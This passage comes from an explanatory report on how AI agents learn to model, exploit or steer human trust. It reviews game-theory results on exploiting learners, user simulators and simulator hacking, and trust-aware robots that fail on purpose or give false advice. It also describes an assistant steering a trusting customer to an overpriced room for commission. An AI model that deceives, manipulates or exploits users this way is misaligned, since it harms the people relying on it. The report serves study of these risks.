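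The investor's rule is crude, and researchers have tested by experiment whether a program can do this to real investors. The example also depends on the trustee's reward, because a trustee that valued the investor's earnings as much as its own would have no reason to alternate.

### Teaching a partner who learns

The forgetful investor never notices that investing has lost them money overall. A person who learns from payoffs would eventually notice, but an agent can plan for that too. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) extends the experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning rule to a population in which some players learn by that rule and others forecast how those learners will adjust. A farsighted forecaster may give up money now to change what the learners do later. This is called strategic teaching.

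In the earlier example, the learning investor either keeps 10 units or sends all 10. Teaching this investor to send is profitable for the trustee only if the money it returns brings in more money later. Suppose the investor has just sent money for the first time, so the trustee holds 30 units, and one more round will follow. Each unit the trustee returns raises the probability that the investor sends again by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is worth at most 2.5% of the next 30 units, or 0.75 units. This is less than the unit returned, so the trustee keeps everything.

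With two more rounds to come, the trustee instead earns more by returning some money now. The effect of the investor's good experience halves each round but still has some influence in the last one. If the trustee returns 15 now, exactly as a fair trustee would, and keeps everything afterwards, it earns an average of 50.9 over the three rounds, compared with 49.1 if it never returns anything. The investor ends with about 23 units but would have had 30 by never sending any.

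The gain is small, and it disappears if the trustee is shortsighted. A Q-learning trustee with a discount factor γ of zero would keep the first 30 units. The trustee also benefits from teaching only if the same investor stays or later investors can see how it treated earlier ones.

### Partners with no regrets

So far the trustee has known the investor's exact rule. Computer scientists have asked how much an agent can gain from a partner about whom it knows only that they learn competently. Their usual standard of competence is regret:

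regret = total payoff of the best single action, played in every round − total payoff the learner received

A no-regret algorithm keeps its average regret per round close to zero over a long game, whatever the other player does. One such algorithm, exponential weights, applies the logit formula to each action's total payoff so far to choose actions. It is a special case of experience-weighted attraction in which past payoffs do not fade and the payoffs of unchosen actions count in full.

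This standard already protects an investor from the alternating trustee, whose victim averages 11 per round. Never investing earns 20 per round, so an investor without regret must average close to 20 or more in the long run.

But protection from large losses doesn't guarantee the partner a good outcome. The Stackelberg value is the most the agent could earn per round if it announced a policy and stuck to it, and the partner then responded as well as possible. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an agent can get almost this much from any no-regret learner, provided that each of the learner's actions is worth playing in some circumstances. The agent only has to keep playing a policy very close to the one it would have announced. Over a long game, the learner gives the best response in all but a small share of the rounds.

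In the invented trust game, a trustee allowed to return any amount would return 21 of every 60 units. The investor keeps sending because 21 is more than the 20 they would have by sending nothing, and the trustee earns 39 per round instead of the 30 it would get by sharing equally. An investor who refused anything less than half would do better than one who accepts anything above 20.

Deng and colleagues use a game much like the one below to show that the agent can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

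| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle, and if the agent plays Top and Bottom equally often, its average payoff when the learner plays Right is 0. The agent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

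Suppose a learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The agent plays Top for 50 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, while Middle falls to −50 and Right stays at 0. Then the agent switches to Bottom. Within about five rounds, Left loses its lead and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 more unit per round than Right, but its total needs the remaining 45 rounds to recover from its earlier losses. While the learner stays on Right, the agent earns 2 per round, about 90 in all.

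The learner meets the ordinary standard, because no single action would have earned more than its total of about 0 over the 100 rounds. Swap regret is a stricter standard that compares each action the learner played with the alternatives, using only the rounds in which it played that action. Here the learner played Right in about 45 rounds where Middle would have earned 1 more each time.

Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can't get noticeably more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with no swap regret. The same cap holds if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows conversely that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an agent can get much more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*,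 reviews a method for converting any ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. A programmer can therefore use this method to protect a program that learns, but not to protect Dana.

The forgetful investor gives the last round too much weight, so the trustee can easily regain trust. The learner in the table has the opposite weakness. It gives round 1 as much weight as round 99, so the agent can build up a good record over many rounds and then exploit it. A longer memory helped the investor, but it would not help someone who still relies on an assistant because of good service from before its developer changed the commission.

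Several newer results concern how easily an agent could find the profitable plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that the best sequence of actions may lead the learner through states that a fixed policy would never produce, and shows that finding it can be computationally hard even when the agent knows the learner's algorithm. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the agent receives advice about how the learner makes decisions, which makes a good strategy much easier to compute. A human model could provide such advice. Some partners are too slow to be worth steering, and *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes no-regret learners against which an agent would need exponentially many rounds to get even close to its Stackelberg value.

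Two other papers show the limits of the protection. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), an agent that knows the exact learning rule can gain extra even in zero-sum games. If the learner has tuned its learning rate well, the total extra gain grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) shows that when players can run out of money, no algorithm can guarantee low swap regret against every opponent, although a learner can still do well against one that doesn't change its behavior.

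All of these guarantees apply to partners who find out what their choices earned them and keep trying alternatives, and Dana does neither. Someone with no-regret habits would occasionally open an itinerary and compare its price with the other available options, however good the assistant's record.

### Partners who expect to be cheated

A fully rational partner goes further than these learners and works out what a selfish agent would do. If the investor is certain that the trustee is selfish and both know which round is the last, the investor never sends any money. The trustee will keep everything in round ten, the last round, so it has no reputation to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

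Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a tiny doubt defeats this argument. In their game, a monopolist faces one potential competitor after another and can either fight each newcomer at a loss or give in. Each competitor thinks there is a small chance that the monopolist likes fighting. In their main example, that chance is one in a thousand. While more than ten rounds remain, even a monopolist that doesn't like fighting would fight any newcomer, so that later competitors still think it might, and so nobody enters. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise conclude that a costly fight against an early competitor can be rational because it deters later ones.

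The same reasoning applies to a reputation for honesty. Suppose the investor in the ten-round game can send either 20 units or nothing. Sending is worthwhile if the chance of getting 30 back is at least 2/3. In the last round, only an honest trustee returns anything, so the investor must be at least two-thirds sure of facing one. With more rounds to go, a selfish trustee has a reason to imitate an honest one, so the investor can be less sure and still send the units. With *n* rounds left, the investor needs to believe that the trustee is honest with a probability of at least (2/3)^n.

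An investor who thinks that 20% of trustees are honest sends money in each of the first seven rounds, since (2/3)^4 is 19.8%. A selfish trustee returns half in the first six rounds. In the seventh, it starts to cheat at random, with a probability of about 41%. Once it cheats, the investor never sends money again.

This case resembles the exploitation in the earlier examples, except that the investor accounts for the risk of being cheated. Investors know that selfish trustees imitate honest ones, so they invest only when the odds justify it. Averaged over both kinds of trustee, they earn about 260, compared with 200 if they never invest, although some lose money in the round when the trustee cheats.

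Reputation restrains a selfish agent only if the agent values the future enough. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist gives in to the first newcomer if it heavily discounts later rounds. In the trust game, a selfish trustee that values the next round at less than half of the present one keeps the first 60 units. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes how an agent becomes credible through reliable service and when it gains by exploiting that credibility. It can gain this way when the stake is unusually large. If the investor sent 200 units in a single round, keeping everything would bring the trustee an extra 300, as much as ten ordinary rounds of fair dealing.

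The investor in this model also stops sending for good after a single unfair return, which makes sense only if honest trustees never fail. An AI agent can give a bad answer because it is dishonest or because it is not very capable. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who is unsure about both qualities and an agent that earns money whenever the user delegates to it. Overstating its confidence brings the agent more work now but harms its reputation. A user who knows that honest agents also make mistakes can't treat one error as proof of bad faith, so a dishonest agent can get away with some deception. That opportunity may not last. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) notes that in reputation models generally, a player whose partner can't observe everything is tempted to use up its informational advantage gradually until none is left.

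Repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it is not always profitable, either. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models an agent whose credibility is a public score that rises and falls automatically with its record. When the model treats the interactions as a continuous flow, no policy gains from such cycles. The alternating trustee profited because a single cheap act of fairness made the investor forget everything. A scoring system that made trust hard to rebuild would have removed the profit.

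Full rationality would protect people from misleading messages even better than from misleading behavior. In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) explains that if two players' interests are opposed and messages don't directly affect payoffs, the receiver ignores the sender's messages in any equilibrium. If a message were informative, the receiver would use it to the sender's disadvantage, so the sender would stop sending it. Yet in 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans concentrated too much of their defense at Calais while the Allies invaded Normandy. Such deception succeeds too often for equilibrium alone to explain it.

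Experiments with repeated trust games weakly support the same conclusion. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) analyzes 25,000 observations from 28 laboratory sessions, in which one player met a series of others over eight rounds. A model in which the short-term players learn from experience, while some long-term players teach them, fitted the data modestly better than an equilibrium model with noisy choices. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, by Chong, Camerer and Ho, presents a later version that also allows some long-term players to be shortsighted. The data don't settle how much people trust because they have reasoned about a stranger's motives and how much because their trust has recently been rewarded. An agent could take more from people who trust for the second reason.

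## How are agents trained on simulated people, and how lifelike are the simulations?

The trustee in the earlier examples knew its investor's rule from the start. An AI agent usually has to learn how people behave, and learning by trial and error takes many trials. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in 1,000 steps of at least 64 conversations each. That is at least 64,000 conversations, more than most companies would let a partly trained agent have with real customers.

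Developers let the agent practice on simulated humans, which are programs that stand in for people. They first record how people play a game or talk to a chatbot, then use the recordings to build one or more simulated humans. As the agent practices with these, reinforcement learning adjusts its policy toward whatever earned the most reward. Finally, they test the agent with real people. Recording people and testing with them are expensive, so developers often skip one or both. They can make up a simulated person without recordings, and they can test the agent on another simulation.

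### Cooking with strangers

Many of these methods come from research on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the researchers' version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and they try to serve as many as they can before time runs out. The kitchens are so cramped that the cooks often block each other.

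Programs that master games usually train by self-play, or practicing with copies of themselves. In chess this prepares them well for human opponents, since an opponent who plays worse than the copy is easier to beat. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, pointed out that this reasoning fails when the players cooperate. In a cooking game, an agent trained by self-play relies on its partner to do what its copy would have done. If the copies have settled on always walking clockwise and a person walks the other way, both players get stuck.

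The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens and trained a neural network to predict a person's next move from the state of the kitchen. This technique, called behavioral cloning, produced a simulated cook that moved roughly as people do, although it sometimes got stuck and needed a rule that made it move at random until it was free. They then trained an agent with this cook as its partner. They also built a second simulated cook from recordings they had set aside, to avoid testing the agent on the simulation it had practiced with. When real people played with the agent, they scored more points on average than people who played with self-trained agents.

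Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without recordings of human play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so each developed its own habits. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training, then trained a final agent with all 96 versions as partners. The early versions prepared it for unskilled partners. In a study with 114 people, the final agent scored higher than both self-trained agents and an agent that had practiced with an imitator of human play, and participants preferred it.

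A population of 96 partners leaves gaps between styles of play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills them with a model that compresses a player's style into a short list of numbers. Each new list produces a new partner, whose style may lie between two recorded ones. With a small amount of human data, the researchers could also generate more partners whose styles are closer to those of real people. Agents that practiced with generated partners did better with real people, whether the model had learned from human games or only from simulated ones.

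### What variety teaches

Practicing with varied partners rewards an agent for adapting to each one. Suppose a kitchen receives ten orders, and a pair of cooks earns 20 points for an order only if one fetches onions while the other handles dishes. If the agent's partner always fetches onions, the agent can learn to handle dishes and earn 200 points without paying attention to its partner. Now suppose half of its partners always fetch onions and the other half always handle dishes. An agent that sticks to one job averages 100 points, while one that spends the first order watching and then takes the job its partner leaves open earns at least 180.

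Reinforcement learning therefore favors a policy that infers what kind of partner it has. The agent learns a human model that nobody built into it, as the travel assistant does when it learns to tell Dana from Omar.

Overcooked can't show what an agent would do with this ability if its interests differed from its partner's, because both players receive the same points. An agent that steers its partner toward the pot by blocking a doorway gains only if the pair serves more soup. The score also leaves out effort, so an agent gains nothing by leaving most of the walking to its partner, and the score wouldn't show it if it did. Losey and Sadigh's robot, by contrast, benefited from leaving plates to the person because carrying them reduced its payoff.

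### Language models that play the user

Chatbot developers use language models to simulate human users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to train an assistant with such a simulator. A language model reads conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and summarizes what each user wanted. The simulator receives this goal and writes messages that pursue it. The assistant sees these messages but not the goal. After at most five exchanges, two other language models read the conversation, compare it with the goal and score the assistant from 0 to 10. The average of their scores is the reward.

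The training algorithm, which Zeng and colleagues also build on, runs a group of conversations from the same starting point and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four conversations earn 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm makes the replies in the last conversation more likely and those in the first less likely. It has no information about why a conversation scored well, so it can reinforce a phrase that happens to work on this particular simulator as well as a useful question.

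Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulator. Three simulators were language models instructed to play a user. A fourth was the same language model, trained further on messages from real users. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, and how it scored with a simulator not used to train any of them.

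| Simulator in training | Win rate over the original assistant | Score with an unfamiliar simulator (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with a random personality | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

The unfamiliar simulator had also learned from real messages, which may have favored the last assistant. A test with 283 people avoids this problem. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants, and chose the better of two replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained on real users' messages to the original in 58.1% of comparisons. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6%, no detectable improvement over the original.

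This second assistant had seemed to do very well in training, where its score with the role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5. The assistant trained on real users' messages scored 88.7 with the same role-player, without having trained with it. A developer who tested both assistants only with the role-player would have thought them equally good.

Suh and colleagues think the role-players were too easy to work with, because they cooperate and write clear, well-organized requests, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. A larger and more capable role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did, raising the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding,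 where success depends less on how the user behaves.

### When the agent learns the simulator instead

An agent can also earn reward through quirks of the simulated human that real people don't share, which researchers call simulator hacking. Zeng and colleagues found signs of it in agents that handle tasks such as changing a booking. The customer's opinion doesn't affect these agents' reward, because a program scores them by comparing the final database with the correct one. But the simulated customer supplies information that the agent needs, so an agent can still gain by learning which phrasings draw out extra hints.

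To test for hacking, the researchers varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks words. Language models pick words with the logit formula, and the temperature is 1 divided by the precision λ. If one of two possible words scores 1 point higher than the other, a model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. A simulator set to 0.1 therefore reacts to the same message in almost the same way every time.

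The agent that practiced with the predictable simulator earned more reward and earned it sooner. The researchers then tested the agents with GPT-4.1 playing the customer instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, which had played the customer in training. On retail tasks, the first agent's success with GPT-4.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its success with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. An agent that had practiced at a temperature of 1 earned less reward in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

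These results show that the first agent had learned something specific to DeepSeek-V3.2, but they do not show what. It may have learned to coax out hints or just grown used to one way of talking. It is also unclear how well the remedy would work with real customers, because GPT-4.1 is another language model. LOGIGEN's main result, a success rate of 79.5% compared with 40.7% before training, comes from tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 again played the customer.

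A higher temperature also varies only how the same agreeable customer phrases things. It doesn't add a suspicious customer or a careless one. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several language models as simulators and giving them different personalities and imperfect habits. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, random personalities helped, but less than training the simulator on real messages.

### Correcting an agreeable simulator

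Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, describe how language models instructed to play a user tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one. This fault is especially easy to exploit, and an assistant that practices with these models can learn to sound confident instead of solving the problem.

The researchers also calculated how much such faults can distort an agent's score. For each turn *i*, counting from 0, let δᵢ be the simulator's error. To compute it, take every possible reply, find the difference between the probability that a real user gives it and the probability that the simulator does, and add up the differences. For a conversation of H turns in which each turn's reward is at most R,

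|score with real users − score with the simulator| ≤ R × (H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1))

The first error has the largest weight because it can change every turn that follows. If the error is 0.1 on each turn and R is 1, the two scores can differ by up to 1.5 out of a possible 5 over five turns, and by up to 5.5 out of a possible 10 over ten turns.

The formula gives an upper limit for an agent whose policy stays fixed, but training changes the policy. Training for reward moves the agent toward conversations in which the simulator responds favorably, and in some of these the simulator is wrong. A simulator that was accurate for the original agent can therefore become inaccurate for the trained one. Suh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly or starting simulated conversations from pieces of real ones.

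Wang and colleagues calibrated the simulator by training it on example conversations before the assistant practiced with it. They tested this on two tasks, editing a document with a user and guiding a student through a mathematics problem. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches a reference text.

| Assistant | Editing score | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
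| Trained with an uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Trained with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it had been without that training, and its conversations grew more than 60% longer. This is stronger evidence for calibration than the mathematics result, because calibration added 2.2 points there and scores varied by more than that between training runs.

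But the example conversations came from a larger language model with access to the correct answers, not from people. The students and authors in the tests were also simulated. The experiment shows that a careful simulator is a better training partner than a gullible one, but not how closely either resembles a person.

Some simulators now also rate the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private opinion of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with separate judges, and took less than half the computation. But an assistant can raise this reward just by changing the simulated user's opinion of it, and language models trained on simulated feedback have learned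 to manipulate users for approval.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Simulators can now imitate people's writing quite well. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from a particular user's. They then showed 360 people a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, and asked which one the user had written. People picked the simulated reply 57% of the time when the replies came from conversations with a chatbot, and 50% of the time when they came from Reddit discussions. The researchers had to limit the reward for seeming human, because in early trials the simulator had learned to seem more human to the judge than the real person did.

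Each of these comparisons covered a single reply. But an agent that practices on a simulated person learns from how that person's choices change in response to its actions, and a simulator can write convincing text while getting those changes wrong.

An early comparison of simulated and real people used the trust game. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play the investor, who has $10 to send, under 53 invented identities. They compared its choices with people's, both in this game and in a version where the recipient can't return anything.

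| Investor | Sent when the trustee can return money | Sent when nothing can come back |
|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust behavior aligned closely with that of people. GPT-4 sent a similar amount of money, and it sent more when the recipient could return some. But when no return was possible, people sent 40% less, while GPT-4 sent only 9% less. GPT-4 was a fair substitute for people in estimating how much they send to strangers. For an agent learning whether returning money is profitable, the size of that reduction matters more, and GPT-4 reproduced less than a quarter of it.

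Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They selected 45 findings about human behavior that later studies supported. The findings came from 12 classic experiments, including the trust game and Nagel's guessing game. They then used ten language models to simulate the participants. In half of the comparisons where the original experiment had found an effect in a particular direction, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were still less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones.

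The models did worst in strategic games, where a player has to anticipate others, and these situations matter most for reliance. Telling the models to act like human participants didn't help on average. Adding a life story improved agreement with some findings and reduced it for others. The best combination of model and instructions reached an agreement score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the researchers estimated that repeating the experiments with new people would score about 0.85. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better. But all 12 experiments date from 2003 or earlier, and the training data probably included descriptions of them, which should have made the test easier.

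Neither study involved an agent that was trying to get something from the simulated person. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, tested such agents in the same five scenarios with simulated and real people. In two scenarios, an AI hiring manager negotiated a salary and a starting date. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, a sales agent could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations, varying the person's personality and five traits of the AI, and then recruited 290 people.

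In the simulated negotiations, the outcome depended mostly on the person's personality. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more, above all whether it showed some of its reasoning. In the sales scenario, showing reasoning to simulated customers lowered a language model's ratings of how truthful the AI was and how much the customers learned, but with real customers it raised both ratings. The real customers themselves found the AI less truthful when they could see its reasoning.

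A developer who relied on the simulation might have decided that showing the AI's reasoning harms customers. But the comparison has weaknesses. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study could hardly detect what that trait does in real people. On average, only about a dozen people per scenario interacted with the version of the AI that hid its reasoning. The statistical method estimates how strong each influence is but doesn't test whether it could be due to chance.

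### Two kinds of error

An unrealistic simulation can teach an agent tricks that fail on real people. Suppose the travel assistant practices on simulated customers, 90% of whom approve any itinerary without opening it. It learns to offer everyone the $190 room, because that earns an average of 0.9 × $20 = $18 in commission, compared with $10 for the $150 room. If only 30% of real customers never look, as in the earlier example, the same policy earns just $6 per customer, because some overpay, like Dana, but most leave, like Omar. A test with real customers would reveal the problem, and the company would have a financial reason to fix it.

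A realistic simulation can teach an agent tricks that work on real people. Suppose the company instead builds its simulated customers from booking records, so 30% of them never look, and lets the assistant see each customer's history. The assistant learns to offer the $190 room only to customers like Dana, which earns 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $10 = $13 per customer, both in the simulation and with real customers. A test with real people would show the training as a success, because it would measure the commission and not the extra $40 that Dana pays.

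The remedies for the first error can make the second more likely. Training with varied partners rewards an agent for working out whom it is dealing with, and human data helps it do so correctly with real people. This benefited users in Suh and colleagues' experiment because the reward measured how well the assistant met their goals. If the reward depended on commissions, the same simulator would help an assistant find customers who don't check. Researchers have already trained agents to maximize their own earnings against a neural network that imitates human investors in the trust game.

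## What do agents do when they track a person's trust?

Dana's assistant has an implicit model of her that is hard to inspect. Engineers have also built robots and decision aids that estimate a person's trust explicitly, so researchers can read the estimate and see which actions it changes.

### Inferring trust from what people allow

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for something, the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The two share one score:

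| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The person risks nothing by letting the robot try a bottle, but letting it try the glass is worth the risk only if the robot succeeds more than 75% of the time.

To find out how trust affects this choice, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 222 people online. People decided each time whether to step in, then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When people stepped in, it stayed the same or dropped slightly. The researchers then fitted a formula for the choice. Let *b* be the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, which depends on their trust. The probability that they let the robot continue is

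P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for a drop)

This is the logit formula for two options, where stepping in has a value of 0. Suppose a trusting person sets *b* to 0.9 for every object, and a wary person sets it to 0.6.

| Object | Trusting person lets the robot continue | Wary person lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 71% | 65% |
| Can | 80% | 40% |
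| Glass | 86% | 14% |

A robot can also run this calculation in reverse to infer a person's trust from what they do. Suppose it starts by assuming the person is equally likely to be trusting or wary. If the person lets it take the glass, the probability that they are trusting rises to 86%. If they let it take a bottle, the probability rises only to 52%, because wary people usually allow that too. Similarly, Dana's assistant would learn more from whether she opens the itinerary for an expensive trip than for a cheap one.

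This planner, like the one for Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot, includes the person's state of mind in its description of the situation. It can't observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these after every move. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. A solution specifies an action for every combination of objects and probabilities, and accounts for how each action will change both the person's trust and the robot's estimate of it.

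The planner in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) estimates a supervisor's trust from their decisions to take over from the robot and from how well the robot handled each incident. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates trust from users' ratings and whether they accept its answers, with acceptance given about 85% of the weight. The chatbot compares this estimate with one of its own trustworthiness and displays a warning if the two are too far apart.

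Some researchers use a hidden Markov model, in which trust has a few levels, such as low and high. People move between levels with probabilities that depend on what just happened, and their current level determines how likely they are to accept the agent's help. The levels can't be observed directly, so researchers find the probabilities that best explain people's recorded choices. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted such a model to 16 people and estimated a 94% chance that a participant began with low trust. The robot had failed during their practice trials, so this figure may reflect the practice more than people's attitudes to robots.

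In all these systems, the word "trust" is partly the researchers' interpretation, because a model fitted only to people's choices can't distinguish trust from habit or fatigue. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) avoids this problem by treating reliance itself as trust. It measures miscalibration as the best possible reward minus the reward the team received. By this measure, Dana loses $40 on each overpriced room, however she feels about the assistant. But the measure works only once someone knows what the right choice was.

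### Building trust and reducing it

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the robot always succeeded, so the team lost points when people stepped in. One version of the robot ignored trust and reached first for the glass, which was worth the most, and many people stopped it. The version that tracked trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, tracking trust reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-tracking robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

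The robot steered people here and they benefited, but it is less clear from the experiments that trust was the reason. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their average trust developed, even though one group stepped in much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more, so people who let the first robot take the glass at the start gained more trust from watching it succeed. The trust-based formula also fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust.

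The researchers then calculated what the robot would do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Too much trust now hurts the team, because the team loses an average of 7.8 points when people let the robot try. The robot's best plan is to reach for the glass immediately, while people are still wary enough to stop it.

A stranger plan appeared when the researchers also let the robot fail deliberately and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot reaches for the can first, which tests the person's trust. If they step in, their trust is already low, and the robot goes for the glass. If they don't, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that the person is likely to take over when it reaches for the glass. Nobody programmed this sequence, which scored −1.36 on average in 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust.

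The robot misleads the person about how well it handles bottles when it drops one on purpose. This is manipulation, even though the person benefits and ends up with a more accurate idea of what would happen to the glass. The robot that fails deliberately was tested only with simulated people, so it is unknown whether the manipulation would work on real ones. The simulated people have a single level of trust for everything the robot does, and they never suspect that it is failing on purpose. A real person might suspect this, and might also conclude that the robot is bad with bottles but still let it try the glass.

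### A robot that benefits from distrust

People sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that plans for this. The robot searches 15 sites with a human partner. At each site it scans for threats and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear before going in. Using the gear takes time, but meeting a threat without it harms the person's health.

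The robot represents trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

A correct recommendation adds 10 to α, and a wrong one adds 20 to β, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do. The person follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. Under disuse, the person ignores the robot and relies on an earlier intelligence report. Under reverse psychology, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

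Suppose α is 50 and β is 100, so trust is 1/3, and the robot has detected a threat. If it honestly recommends the gear to someone who uses reverse psychology, they wear it a third of the time. If it recommends leaving the gear behind, they wear it two thirds of the time. Because the false recommendation turns out to be wrong, β rises to 120 and trust falls to 0.29. At the next site, a false recommendation will produce the right choice 71% of the time. Building trust through honest recommendations would be slower, since the robot would have to be right six times in a row to raise trust above one half.

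The robot benefits from lowering trust even when trust starts at exactly 50%. If α and β are both 100, correct and wrong recommendations work equally well at this site. But a correct recommendation raises trust only to 52%, while a wrong one lowers it to 45%, which makes the person's next response easier to predict. The planner therefore chooses a wrong recommendation, because it needs a predictable response and strong distrust makes the person as predictable as strong trust does.

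Under disuse, the robot no longer has this reason to give false advice, which would mislead the people who follow it and have no effect on the others. The robot therefore tells the truth and does better when people trust it. But when the researchers had the planner treat the intelligence report as more accurate than the robot's own sensors, the planner favored low trust, because people then did better on their own.

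To correct the false advice, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward, a bonus for each recommendation that is right. At site *k* the bonus is 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. For comparison, the combined penalty for time and health at a site is between 6 and 110 points. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 1/3. The mission scores do not include the bonus.

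| Robot's human model and reward | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology, with bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

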